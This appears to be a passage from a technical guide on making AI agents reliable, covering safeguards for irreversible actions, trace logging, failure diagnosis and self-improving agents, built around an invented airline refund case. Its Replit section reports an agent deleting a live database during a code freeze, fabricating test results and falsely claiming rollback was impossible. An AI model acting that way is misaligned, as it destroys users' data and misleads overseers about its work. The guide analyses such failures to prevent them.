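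Until someone tests that, it seems reasonable in desktop work to give the agent two or three steps to correct a harmless error, then send it a specific correction or return it to a checkpoint. If the same step fails again, the harness should hand the task to a person, along with what the agent has done, what it has confirmed and what remains unknown. An employee who receives only "refund failed" may issue the refund a second time. Employees' time is limited, so the airline can't hand them every small error, but it should hand over the task immediately if the agent's next step could do permanent damage.

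### Actions that nobody can undo

Retries, votes and checkpoints work only when the developer can discard a wrong attempt. Restoring a database won't recall an email or bring back money that has left the airline's account. A checker whose accepted results are 91% right may be good enough for draft messages that an employee will edit, but it is far too unreliable for payments. Actions that can't be undone need safeguards before they happen, and they should come as late in the task as possible, after the other checks have passed.

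A preview shows what an action would do without doing it. A manager who expected to delete 12 records can spot the mistake in "Delete 1,206 customer records" but not in "clean up the test data". The tool should produce the preview from the same code that performs the action, then do only what the preview described. If the records have changed since the preview, the tool should refuse to act and produce a new preview.

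Confirmation works best when software enforces it. If the model is only told to ask first, it may skip the question or misread a vague reply as consent. The harness can instead issue a one-time code when the customer presses a button, and the payment tool can reject any call without that code. People often approve things without reading them, so the airline should reserve confirmation for the few actions that deserve attention.

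Developers can also make some permanent actions reversible for a limited time. A delete tool can hide records for 30 days before erasing them, and a payment tool can hold large refunds for an hour. The agent shouldn't be able to shorten either period or delete the backups. These delays protect the airline only if someone notices the mistake before they end.

The harness must supply the request identifier, a unique key that stops a retried refund from being paid twice. It should create the identifier once, store it before sending anything, and send the same one on every retry. If the identifier arrives again with a different amount, the payment system should reject the request.

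This protection fails if every attempt gets a new identifier, which is likely if the model makes one up for each call. It also fails if the harness restores a checkpoint from before it created the identifier, because the harness will create a second identifier when the agent reaches the payment step again. The airline can avoid this by deriving the identifier from the booking and the reason for the refund, or by storing it where restoring a checkpoint won't erase it.

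### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, tried "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI agent. He first blogged about it on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He was using Replit, a platform that combines a coding agent with hosting and a database for the finished app, to build a front end for a database of business contacts.

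Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, which meant making no further changes. On 18 July, the ninth day of the experiment, he posted that it had deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation. In the screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, it called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment", wrote that it had "panicked", and admitted ignoring an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

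The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry also lists fabricated test results, fake data and an incorrect statement that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin seems to have believed that statement at first, but The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that covers database changes. The data was recovered, though accounts differ on how. Some say Lemkin ran the rollback himself, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

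Most of what the public knows comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The agent's confession is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a deletion will write a plausible explanation, and "panicked" is a common one in human stories about accidents. That explanation also doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix. It is more useful to know that the agent had a working login to the live database and that the freeze existed only as text in its instructions, so nothing in the software stopped the command. The false statement about the rollback was a grounding failure, because the agent could have looked up the answer in its own platform's documentation.

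Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive apologised. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists two of the company's fixes, separate databases and a safer rollback. Separating the databases addresses the cause more directly than a stronger warning in the agent's instructions would. If an agent building an app can access only a development copy, the same command deletes test data and leaves the contacts of 1,200 executives intact.

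## Recording runs and finding the cause of failures

Outsiders had to reconstruct the Replit deletion largely from one customer's screenshots. A company that runs its own agent can keep a full trace of every run, which makes it much easier to find out what happened, though finding out why is harder.

Suppose a customer, Ms Ruiz, has booked two trips to Denver, on 14 and 21 November, and the airline has cancelled both flights. She asks for a refund for the first trip and a new flight for the second. A shortened trace of the refund might look like this:

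| Step | Action | Result | Time taken | Uses results of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_booking`, surname "Ruiz" | KX4T9P (14 Nov) and MB7Q2R (21 Nov), both cancelled | 0.4 s | – |
| 2 | `get_policy`, "cancelled flights" | Refund the fare and the seat fee | 0.3 s | – |
| 3 | `calculate_refund`, MB7Q2R, "airline_cancelled" | $610 | 0.2 s | Step 1 |
| 4 | `issue_refund`, MB7Q2R, $610 | Confirmation number | 1.1 s | Steps 1 and 3 |
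| 5 | Message to Ms Ruiz | Run ends | – | Step 4 |

No step returned an error, but the agent refunded the wrong trip. The airline found out two days later, when Ms Ruiz asked what had happened to her new flight.

### What a trace should contain

The table doesn't show whether the agent still had Ms Ruiz's message in its context window when it chose a booking at step 3. If it did, the agent misread the request. If the harness had cut the message to save space, the harness is at fault. To reconstruct the run, an engineer needs at least these records:

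| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The full input and output of every model call | Did the context window contain the date 14 November? |
| Every tool call, with its raw result or error | Did the search return both bookings? |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and refund policy | Did these failures begin after last Tuesday's change to the prompt? |
| Permissions | Could the agent pay $610 without approval? |
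| Times, tokens and costs | Did the agent retry after a timeout? |
| Links between steps | Which search result did the payment depend on? |
| The final state of the database | Which booking did the payment system refund? |

Recording the inputs to each step as well as the outputs helps to find the cause of a failure, though the inputs repeat much of the same text. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems into a benchmark called TraceElephant and had a separate agent look for the step responsible. It found the step in 30% of runs when it had the complete traces, in 19% when it lacked the inputs to each step, and in 17% when the task instructions and the system's configuration were also missing.

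In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods by where they record, what they record and how they do it. A method can record the whole run, individual calls to models and tools, or messages between agents and systems. It may capture context, inputs and results, times and costs, reasoning, and permissions. The recording code can sit inside the harness or at a boundary, such as a gateway that every payment passes through.

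Logs from the harness include what the agent had read, but they may be missing the last payment if the harness crashed. Logs from the gateway include every payment but not what led to it. An engineer can match the two if they carry the same run identifier, but only a few of the methods in the survey combine both kinds of log.

The survey also found that logs usually contain inputs, results and times, but much less often contain reasoning, permissions or the links between cooperating agents. A log can therefore run to thousands of lines without showing why the agent acted or whether it had permission.

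OpenTelemetry, a widely supported standard for collecting records from software, arranges them as spans. Each span covers one operation and identifies the larger operation it belongs to. OpenInference adds conventions for model calls, retrieved documents and tools. These standards let an airline change its analysis software without rewriting its logging code, but developers still have to decide what to record.

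For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 artificial failures much like Ms Ruiz's. In each, one step selects a valid reference to the wrong record, later steps update that record successfully, and a final check finds the mismatch. Five models then looked for the step that had introduced the error. With the full trace, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found it 97.2% of the time. When the trace kept only the fields that map directly onto generic OpenTelemetry conventions, the models still detected almost every failure, but none found the step that caused it in more than 0.5% of cases. In a further test, removing only the record of what each step had selected reduced every model's score to zero. These results are a reason to log each choice explicitly, which developers can do within OpenTelemetry by adding their own fields.

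A trace is also poor evidence if the agent can edit it. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues found that few systems report any protection against tampering. The simplest precaution is to have the harness write traces to storage that the agent has no permission to change.

### Provenance graphs

A trace lists steps in order of time, but a step may depend on a result from fifty steps earlier and have nothing to do with the step before it. A provenance graph shows these dependencies. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, describe software that builds one from an ordinary log after the run. The graph contains actions, such as tool calls, and pieces of data, such as booking numbers. The software links every action to the data it produced, then looks for later actions that used the data. It adds a link from a piece of data e to a later action a if

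K(e) ∩ refs(a) ≠ ∅

where K(e) is the set of strings that identify the data, such as a filename or a booking number, and refs(a) is the set of references in the action's inputs. In words, the two must share at least one identifier.

In Ms Ruiz's run, the number MB7Q2R links the search to the calculation and the payment. The search also returns KX4T9P, the booking she asked about, but no later step uses it. That is a strong clue to the cause of the failure.

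Other links are less certain. The $610 in the payment probably came from the calculator, but another record could contain the same amount. AgentTrails stores matches like this as candidates, and a language model proposes which of them to add. Ordinary software rejects any proposal that would make a result depend on a later step. The inferred links stay distinguishable from the exact ones, so an engineer can check them. The policy lookup may have no link at all, because no later call repeats its contents. The agent may well have relied on it anyway, so a missing link is only weak evidence that an agent ignored something.

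The software can also merge the graphs of several runs by grouping similar actions, even if they occurred in a different order. In one example, the best of three runs by a biomedical agent went directly from the data to the analysis, while the other two took detours. An airline might find from a merged graph that most successful runs search by surname and date, while most failed ones search by surname alone. Wu and colleagues describe the system as preliminary. They have labelled 234 links in ten traces by hand, but they haven't yet published how many of these the software recovers.

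### Reading 100 failed runs

To find out how an agent usually fails, an engineer has to read a fair number of traces. They take a random sample of failed runs, read each from the beginning, and write down the first thing that went wrong. The note should be specific enough to suggest a fix, such as "Chose the 21 November booking when the customer asked about the 14th" rather than "reasoning error". The engineer then groups similar notes, counts each group, and fixes the most common or most serious problems.

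Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, used a stricter version on 170 failed runs. Their annotators marked every mistake in a run, then picked the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. This avoids blaming the failure on an early mistake that the agent later repaired. They merged similar notes into categories until new runs showed no new kinds of failure. Then they settled the definitions and went back over the earlier runs, since a person's idea of a category tends to drift over the course of a hundred traces.

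For the airline, an invented set of 100 failed runs might produce this count:

| First thing that went wrong | Runs | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up after a tool error, so an employee had to finish | 34 | $8 | $272 |
| Left out the seat fee | 27 | $35 | $945 |
| Chose the wrong booking | 16 | $90 | $1,440 |
| Stated a rule that isn't in the policy | 13 | $50 | $650 |
| Paid twice after a timeout | 4 | $455 | $1,820 |
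| Other or unclear | 6 | $20 | $120 |

Giving up is the most common failure and one of the least expensive, while the four double payments account for more than a third of the total cost. Four cases are too few to estimate precisely how common double payments are, and their true share of failed runs could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Now that the engineer knows the pattern, a short program can search every trace for it and give an exact count without anyone reading more traces.

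The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that developers build their first set of failure categories from their own traces. Ready-made categories can hide a problem or make it look like a different one. Yao and colleagues blamed just over half of GPT-4o's failures in the τ-bench shop on wrong inputs or wrong information. Barke and colleagues examined 39 other failed GPT-4o runs in the same shop and attributed a third to requests that lacked necessary information, a fifth to misread tool results, and none to invalid tool calls. Much of the difference probably comes from the categories, though some may come from the runs.

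The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, has the same limitation. Six experts helped develop it from more than 200 tasks in seven multi-agent systems. Its 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Barke and colleagues point out that it has no label for an invalid tool call or a system outage. An airline with a single agent would need both labels but could ignore most of the ones about cooperation.

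People can apply categories like these consistently. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

MAST has a kappa of 0.88, the score two people would get if they agreed on 91% of runs and would agree on 25% by chance. Barke and colleagues report 0.89 for their nine categories, but on only 30 runs. High agreement means that the definitions are clear, but it doesn't show that they are useful for a particular agent.

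Another choice is whether a run may have more than one label. Barke and colleagues allow one cause per run, which makes counting easy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several, because failures can have several interacting causes. The double payment required both the lost reply and the missing request key, so a single label would leave out one cause.

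### Failures that raise no error

When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, it noticed that the model kept adding "2025" to its queries unnecessarily, which biased the results and made them worse. Each query was a valid call that returned real pages, so an error monitor would have found nothing. A single query with a year in it also looks reasonable, so the pattern stands out only across many traces. Anthropic fixed the problem by improving the tool's description, but doesn't report how often it occurred or how much it reduced accuracy.

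According to InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), silent failures were also one of the main concerns at a recent discussion among engineers who run AI systems. Silent failures can easily outnumber visible ones. Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 refunds and 100 of them end in an error. If 2% of the other 9,900 are wrong, the airline has 198 silent failures, about twice the number of visible ones. The airline therefore needs to read some of the runs that look successful too.

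Customer complaints are useful for finding failures, but they are a biased sample. Suppose 270 customers don't get their seat fee back and 40 are paid twice. If 60% of the underpaid customers complain but only 5% of the overpaid ones do, the airline will receive 162 complaints about seat fees and two about double payments. An engineer who reads only complaints would conclude that the seat fee problem is 81 times as common as double payment, when it is about seven times as common. Runs with a thumbs-down rating and runs that crashed are biased samples too, for similar reasons.

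A purely random sample has the opposite drawback, because most of the traces will be fine. A better plan is to read more of the suspicious runs and correct for it afterwards:

overall failure rate = Σ (group's share of all runs × failure rate in that group)

If 500 of the 10,000 runs contain a retry, the engineer might read 100 of those and 100 of the rest. If 20 of the runs with retries and one of the others failed, the raw failure rate is 21 in 200, or 10.5%. The corrected rate, which weights each group by its share of all runs, is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2%.

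### Which step was the cause?

The failure came to light two days after the run, when Ms Ruiz complained. The last damaging step in the trace is the payment, but the payment tool did exactly what the agent requested, so a developer who started there would fix the wrong thing. The cause came earlier, but how much earlier depends on how "cause" is defined.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, a mistake is decisive when

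Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

This definition points to step 1 if a vague search counts as a mistake, because a search by surname and date would have returned only the right booking. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. The vague search's results included the right booking, so they would probably choose step 3, where the agent picked the wrong one. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure becomes inevitable. If another component was supposed to catch the mistake, they assign the failure to that component, so they would choose step 4 if the harness was supposed to compare the dates before any payment.

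Each definition leads to a different fix: a search tool that requires a date, a clearer instruction about choosing between bookings, or a working check before payment. The airline might want all three. But people who label traces together need to agree on one definition before they start, or they will be counting different things.

Replaying the run can test a claim about why it failed. The harness restores the context from just before step 3 and changes one thing, for example by removing the 21 November booking from the search results. The agent then continues with simulated tools, so no money moves. Anthropic's investigators used this method on the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, editing the evidence in the replays.

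One successful replay with a change proves little, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. The engineer has to replay the run several times both with and without the change. Suppose the agent picks the wrong booking in 9 of 20 unchanged replays, but in only 1 of 20 when each search result begins with the travel date. That is good evidence that the layout of the results contributed to the failure.

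A replay may not work if the provider has withdrawn the model version, or if a changed run makes a call for which the trace has no saved result. Replays have also improved automatic diagnosis only modestly so far. When Chen and colleagues let their diagnostic agent rerun the system to test its hypotheses, the agent found the right step in 33% of runs, up from 30%.

### How well people and models find the cause

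Even experts find it hard to locate the decisive step. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In TraceElephant, independent annotators agreed less on the step (0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) than on the component responsible (0.72). Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, so 100 failed runs would take one person about a working week.

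An LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels another model's runs, can read the traces, but it often misidentifies the cause of a failure. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 on systems of several cooperating agents, mainly with GPT-4o as the judge. Accuracy in naming the responsible agent was highest, at 53.5%, when the judge read the whole log at once. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, but accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

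Later methods do better. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports 23% to 38% accuracy in identifying the exact step on part of the same data. *ReCast* (2026) counts an average of 25 candidate steps per run in 175 of the TraceElephant runs, so the 30% that Chen and colleagues achieved across their full set is far better than chance.

Barke and colleagues' software derives rules from the tool definitions and the company's policy, checks every step against them, and passes the violations to the judge, GPT-5. For example, if a tool returns a list of products, the software can recount them and check the count against the number the agent gave the customer. This raised accuracy on the exact step from 30% to 43% in the τ-bench shop, but only from 33% to 36% on long web and file tasks. Accuracy reached 82.5% on cloud service incidents, but those runs had a median of three steps, and the judge had already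 scored 80% on them without the violations.

Newer models still usually miss the decisive step. When Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of the TraceElephant runs, the models found it only 10% to 24% of the time, although two of them had scored 97% on the artificial failures. Zhu and Pu shortened long inputs, which may have removed some evidence. Still, the drop is a good reason to distrust results from artificial faults, which are much tidier than real ones. Disagreement among experts also limits these scores, because a judge can be marked wrong for choosing a step that some experts would have chosen.

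Some wrong diagnoses are close to the true cause. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 often picked a later step in the same chain of events, such as the final check or the submission of the answer. An engineer who reads backwards from there may soon reach the cause. Other mistakes are more misleading. In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, an agent planned as though it had downloaded a PDF when it had not, but the judge attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later in the run.

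Models also name a cause when the evidence doesn't identify one. Zhu and Pu built pairs of traces that looked identical to the judge but had different causes of failure, and told the models to report insufficient evidence in such cases. With the most detailed of these traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single cause every time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 12.5% of the time. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced this to 39% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude, but changed nothing for DeepSeek and Qwen. A developer should test whether a judge will decline to name a cause before trusting its diagnoses.

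### Using a judge to count failures

A judge that is often wrong about individual runs may still give useful totals across many runs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures in their hand-built system. Judges are also cheap. Barke and colleagues' basic judge cost about $0.05 per run, and a version with rule checks cost $0.18.

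Totals are reliable only if the judge can recognise every important category. On τ-bench, Barke and colleagues' judge correctly labelled all the misread tool results but none of the failures caused by missing information in the request. Those made up a third of all failures, more than any other category. A chart based on the judge's labels would have left out the agent's most common problem, and an engineer who saw only the judge's average accuracy of 47% couldn't have known it was missing.

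The remedy is to label a sample by hand and measure the judge separately for each category. The engineer can then correct its totals:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of failed runs as "wrong booking". In the hand-labelled sample, it catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The true share is then about (12 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 9%. This correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the remaining runs, so the engineer should repeat the check when the agent or the judge changes. It can't estimate the share of a category that the judge never detects.

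### What the agent writes about its reasons

Many traces include the model's explanation of what it is about to do. Reading it is often the quickest way to form a theory about a failure. If the agent wrote "the customer's next trip is on 21 November" before step 3, the engineer knows to check that date.

An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice. Anthropic warns that what agents leave out of their feedback can matter more than what they include, and advises developers to also read the raw tool calls and results. When a trace contains no reasoning, some analysis software reconstructs it from inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues note in their logging survey that such reconstructions are inferences the original agent never wrote. Engineers should treat both written and reconstructed reasoning as hypotheses to test with replays.

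This is consistent with Zhu and Pu's finding that diagnosis depends on a record of each decision. The record they removed contained what a step had selected, not the model's explanation for it. The harness can log that the agent selected MB7Q2R from two results without relying on the model's explanation.

### Private data in traces

The records needed to diagnose failures are also the most sensitive. A refund trace can contain a name, travel dates, a payment reference, and perhaps news of a relative's death. Barke and colleagues advise developers to handle logs carefully for this reason, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists auditing that protects privacy as an open problem.

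Deleting the contents of every message and result would protect customers but make most failures impossible to trace. When Zhu and Pu replaced all of this content with the word "redacted", their models found the origin of at most 0.5% of the artificial failures and none of the real ones.

Consistent code names are a promising compromise. If the software replaces KX4T9P with "booking A" and MB7Q2R with "booking B" everywhere in the trace, an engineer can still see that the customer asked about one and the agent refunded the other. Zhu and Pu didn't test this, since they used the same word for every value. Even with code names, a route and a date may be enough to identify a passenger.

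The airline could keep full traces for a few weeks, accessible only to the few people who investigate failures, and keep the coded versions for longer. It should never log card numbers or passwords, which rarely help explain a failure. If its LLM judge runs on another company's servers, the airline should apply the code names before it sends the traces.

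## Turning logged runs into improvements

Finding the cause of a failure helps only if someone changes the agent, and a change can make the agent worse. Developers usually work in a cycle of turning a failure into a repeatable test, changing one thing, running the old and new tests several times, releasing the new version to a few users, and watching the results.

### One refund failure, from trace to release

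For example, Ms Ruiz asked for a refund on her 14 November trip, but the agent refunded her 21 November trip. In the replays, the agent picked the wrong booking 9 times out of 20, but only once when each search result began with the travel date.

To build a test, the engineer copies the customer's two bookings into a practice database, has a simulated customer send the same message, and connects the agent to a payment system that moves no money. The run passes if the database ends up with one refund for KX4T9P and none for MB7Q2R. An agent that always picks the earliest booking would also pass, so the engineer adds variants. In one, the customer wants the later trip refunded. In another, the search lists the bookings in the opposite order. In a third, the customer gives no date and the agent should ask for one.

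The engineer then changes only the layout of the search results. If they also rewrote the prompt and the score rose, they couldn't tell which change had helped, or whether one had made the agent worse.

Both versions run every test several times. The old version got this case right in 11 of 20 replays, so it would have about a 5% chance of passing five times in a row. The older tests matter as much as the new one because putting the date first might push the cancellation status to the end of each result, and the agent might then start refunding flights that are still going to depart.

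When an engineer tests a change on cases the agent has failed, the comparison is misleading unless they rerun the old version on those cases too. Suppose they collect 40 failed runs on tasks that the agent gets right half the time. About 20 would pass if rerun with no change, so a useless change would seem to fix half the failures.

If the tests go well, the airline gives the new version to 5% of customers, chosen at random. This trial is better at catching new problems than at confirming the fix. Suppose 200 of the airline's 10,000 monthly refunds involve two similar bookings, and the old version gets 5% of those wrong. The trial would include only about ten such refunds a month, and even the old version would have a 60% chance of handling all ten correctly. But the trial can quickly reveal a jump in errors or abandoned conversations. To check the fix, the airline can run a short program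 that compares the date in each customer's request with the date of the refunded flight, and keep it running after the full release.

### Why both versions should attempt the same tests

Suppose the airline has 200 tests, of which the old version passes 140 (70%) and the new one 152 (76%). If each version had attempted its own random set of 200, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points. A six-point gap could then easily be luck, since one version might have been given easier tests.

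When both versions attempt the same tests, a hard test tends to lower both scores, and much of that luck cancels out:

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tests. The results might look like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 136 | 4 |
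| Old version fails | 16 | 44 |

The standard error is now 2.2 points. The versions get different results on 20 tests, and the new one passes 16 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. McNemar's test makes this comparison.

A developer who runs each task several times can also compare how many runs succeed on each task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines. It can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two, which McNemar's test misses if a task counts as solved only when every run succeeds.

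Even with pairing, luck can mislead a developer who tries many changes and keeps the best. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all have a 70% chance of passing each of 50 tests. The best of them will typically score just over 80% by luck alone, and the developer will expect an improvement of more than ten points that doesn't exist. This is a simple form of overfitting, in which a system becomes better at the tests without becoming better at the job. The usual protection is a held-out test set, made up of tasks that the developer uses only to check the final choice. It gradually loses its value if the developer keeps making changes in response to its scores.

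### Agents that rewrite tools

The lesson from Ms Ruiz's case went into a tool. Anthropic has automated this kind of repair for its internal tools for Slack and for Asana, a project management service. Its developers first wrote tasks based on real work, each with a result that software or a model could check. In one good task, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and work out whether other customers were affected. A weak version gives the agent the customer's number and the exact phrase to search for.

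An agent attempted the tasks, and the developers pasted the transcripts into Claude Code, which analysed them and rewrote the tools. Claude Code could revise many tools at once, which helped keep their descriptions consistent. On held-out tasks, the rewritten tools did better than those Anthropic's researchers had written by hand.

This is good evidence that agents can find improvements that experts miss. However, Anthropic measured average accuracy, not whether agents succeeded on every run. The tasks also came from one company. Claude both rewrote and used the tools, so the new descriptions may suit Claude better than other models.

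The method depends on an accurate grader. One that is too strict rejects correct answers over punctuation, and one that is poorly designed can reward runs that didn't achieve the goal. Suppose a rewritten `issue_refund` returns "refund complete" as soon as the payment system accepts a request. The agent's messages would become more confident, and an LLM judge that read only those messages would pass more runs, even though the number of customers who got their money hadn't increased. The grader should check the database, and the agent that rewrites the tools should have no access to the grader's code or the expected answers.

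### Instructions that grow from experience

A developer can also put the lesson in the agent's instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this with a search over prompts. The search starts with a pool that contains only the original prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the system on a few training tasks.
2. Give a language model the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and have it rewrite the prompt.
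3. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks and discard it if the score doesn't rise.
4. Otherwise, test it on a larger validation set and add it to the pool.

The search picks its starting prompt from those that score best on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that are best on many. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still contribute to later versions if it is the only one that handles group bookings.

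Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a method that changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. With the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored 6% higher on average across six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO's 24,000. They argue that a trace contains much more information than a score, which makes sense because a score of zero doesn't show what to fix. But the results are averages, and the six tasks were mostly question answering, mathematics and following instructions, so they are weak evidence about long jobs with many tools.

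Repeatedly rewriting an agent's advice can erase lessons from earlier rounds. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated apps such as email and music players. After 60 rounds, an older method had built up 18,282 tokens of advice, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. In the next round, the model condensed the advice to 122 tokens, and the agent's accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no advice.

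Their own method, ACE, stores advice as separate items instead of rewriting the whole text. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. After a run, one model call extracts lessons from the trace and another turns them into a few new or revised items. Ordinary code merges these into the list, and the system removes near-duplicates. ACE beat the methods it was compared with by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones, and it reduced the time needed to adapt by 86.9%. It can also learn without correct answers, from signals such as whether the agent's code ran. That would be a poor signal for a refund, because every call in Ms Ruiz's run succeeded.

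A long list of advice doesn't always help enough to justify the tokens it uses. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested ACE on three text classification datasets in *Meta-Harness*. ACE scored 40.9% with about 51,000 tokens of added context, while giving the model all the labelled examples scored 40.8% with about 12,000. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and ACE wasn't built mainly for classification, but a developer should try the simple alternative first. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has agents improve the procedure for writing advice as well as the advice itself. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE from 4.8 times fewer runs.

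### Memories of earlier runs

Instructions apply to every run, which is wasteful if a lesson concerns only group bookings. A memory system stores lessons separately and adds only the relevant ones to the context window. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, extract three kinds of tip from traces:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
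| A clean success | Check the basket, address and payment method before starting a checkout |
| A failure that the agent repaired | If checkout fails because there is no payment method, add one before retrying |
| A success that took too many steps | Empty the basket with one call instead of removing items one at a time |

A model divides each run into parts, such as logging in or retrieving data, and writes two to four tips for each part. It removes names and other details so that a tip about logging in to a music app can also help with a payment app. The system then groups similar tips, merges duplicates and tries to resolve contradictions. When a new task arrives, the system either fetches the tips whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the task or has a language model choose the tips.

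Fang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on 168 AppWorld tasks that hadn't been used to produce the tips. Each scenario in AppWorld has three task variants. When a model chose the tips, the share of tasks completed rose from 69.6% to 73.2%, and the share of scenarios with all three variants completed rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. On the hardest tasks, that share rose from 19.1% to 47.6%.

The scenario score comes closer to measuring reliability than an average does, but it compares different tasks rather than repeated runs of the same task. The percentages also correspond to small numbers. The agent completed six more tasks and eight more scenarios, and on the hardest scenarios it went from 4 to 10 out of 21. Completed scenarios could rise by more than completed tasks because the remaining failures were concentrated in fewer scenarios.

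Tips can also lower an agent's success rate. When the system fetched tips from only the three most similar earlier tasks, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks, fewer than it completed with no memory. On easy tasks from the training set, which the agent had always completed without help, tips lowered its success rate to 94.4%.

A more serious danger is that a wrong lesson spreads. When nobody has labelled a run as a success or failure, Fang and colleagues' system infers the outcome from signs in the agent's own reasoning, such as whether it noticed an error. Ms Ruiz's run would look like a clean success. The system might store the advice "search by surname and refund the latest cancelled booking", later agents would follow it, and their traces would seem to confirm it. The airline should therefore check the outcome of a refund before storing a lesson from it. Each tip links to the run it came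 from, so an engineer can trace a bad tip and delete it, but they would also have to find any tips drawn from runs that had used it.

Some memory systems learn only from successes, which can teach an agent a bad habit. Suppose 120 refund runs hit a timeout. In 100 of them, the agent retries at once, and 10 of those customers are refunded twice. In the other 20, the agent checks the refund's status first, and all 20 go well. Of the 110 successful runs, 90 retried at once, so a system that learned only from successes would probably recommend retrying at once. The failures show why checking first is better. *ReasoningBank* (2025) draws lessons from both successes and failures. It can also have the agent attempt a task several times, then compare the good and bad attempts.

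### Harness code that an agent edits

Some lessons belong in the harness, such as a rule about what to keep when the context window fills up. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee and colleagues have a coding agent write new versions of the harness. The agent has a folder with the code, scores and traces of every earlier version. It looks for the causes of failures, writes a new version, and after the evaluation adds the results to the folder. A typical search tests about 60 versions over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

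Access to the raw traces made a large difference in the text classification test. The median version scored 50.0% when the coding agent could read them, 34.9% with scores and summaries, and 34.6% with scores alone. The summaries evidently left out what the agent needed to find the faults. In another search, two early versions combined a code fix with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than the original. The coding agent suspected the prompt and tested the code changes separately, which matched the airline engineer's rule of changing one thing at a time. It later settled on a safer addition.

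The best classification harness scored 48.6% on test data, against 40.9% for ACE. A harness for olympiad mathematics raised accuracy on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Evidence from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, is weaker. The new harness beat a leading hand-built one by 76.4% to 74.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the scoring, and the gap amounts to fewer than two tasks. They did check the code for answers to specific tasks.

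Later work has raised doubts about such gains. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split a corrected version of Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. AHE, another harness-editing system, left average success on the final test unchanged at 63.2%. The paper also compared harness editing with simply making several attempts. With a budget of five attempts and no test results to guide it, editing the harness gave 67.4% on the full benchmark, below the original harness's 68.2%. Having the model choose the best of five ordinary attempts gave 72.3%.

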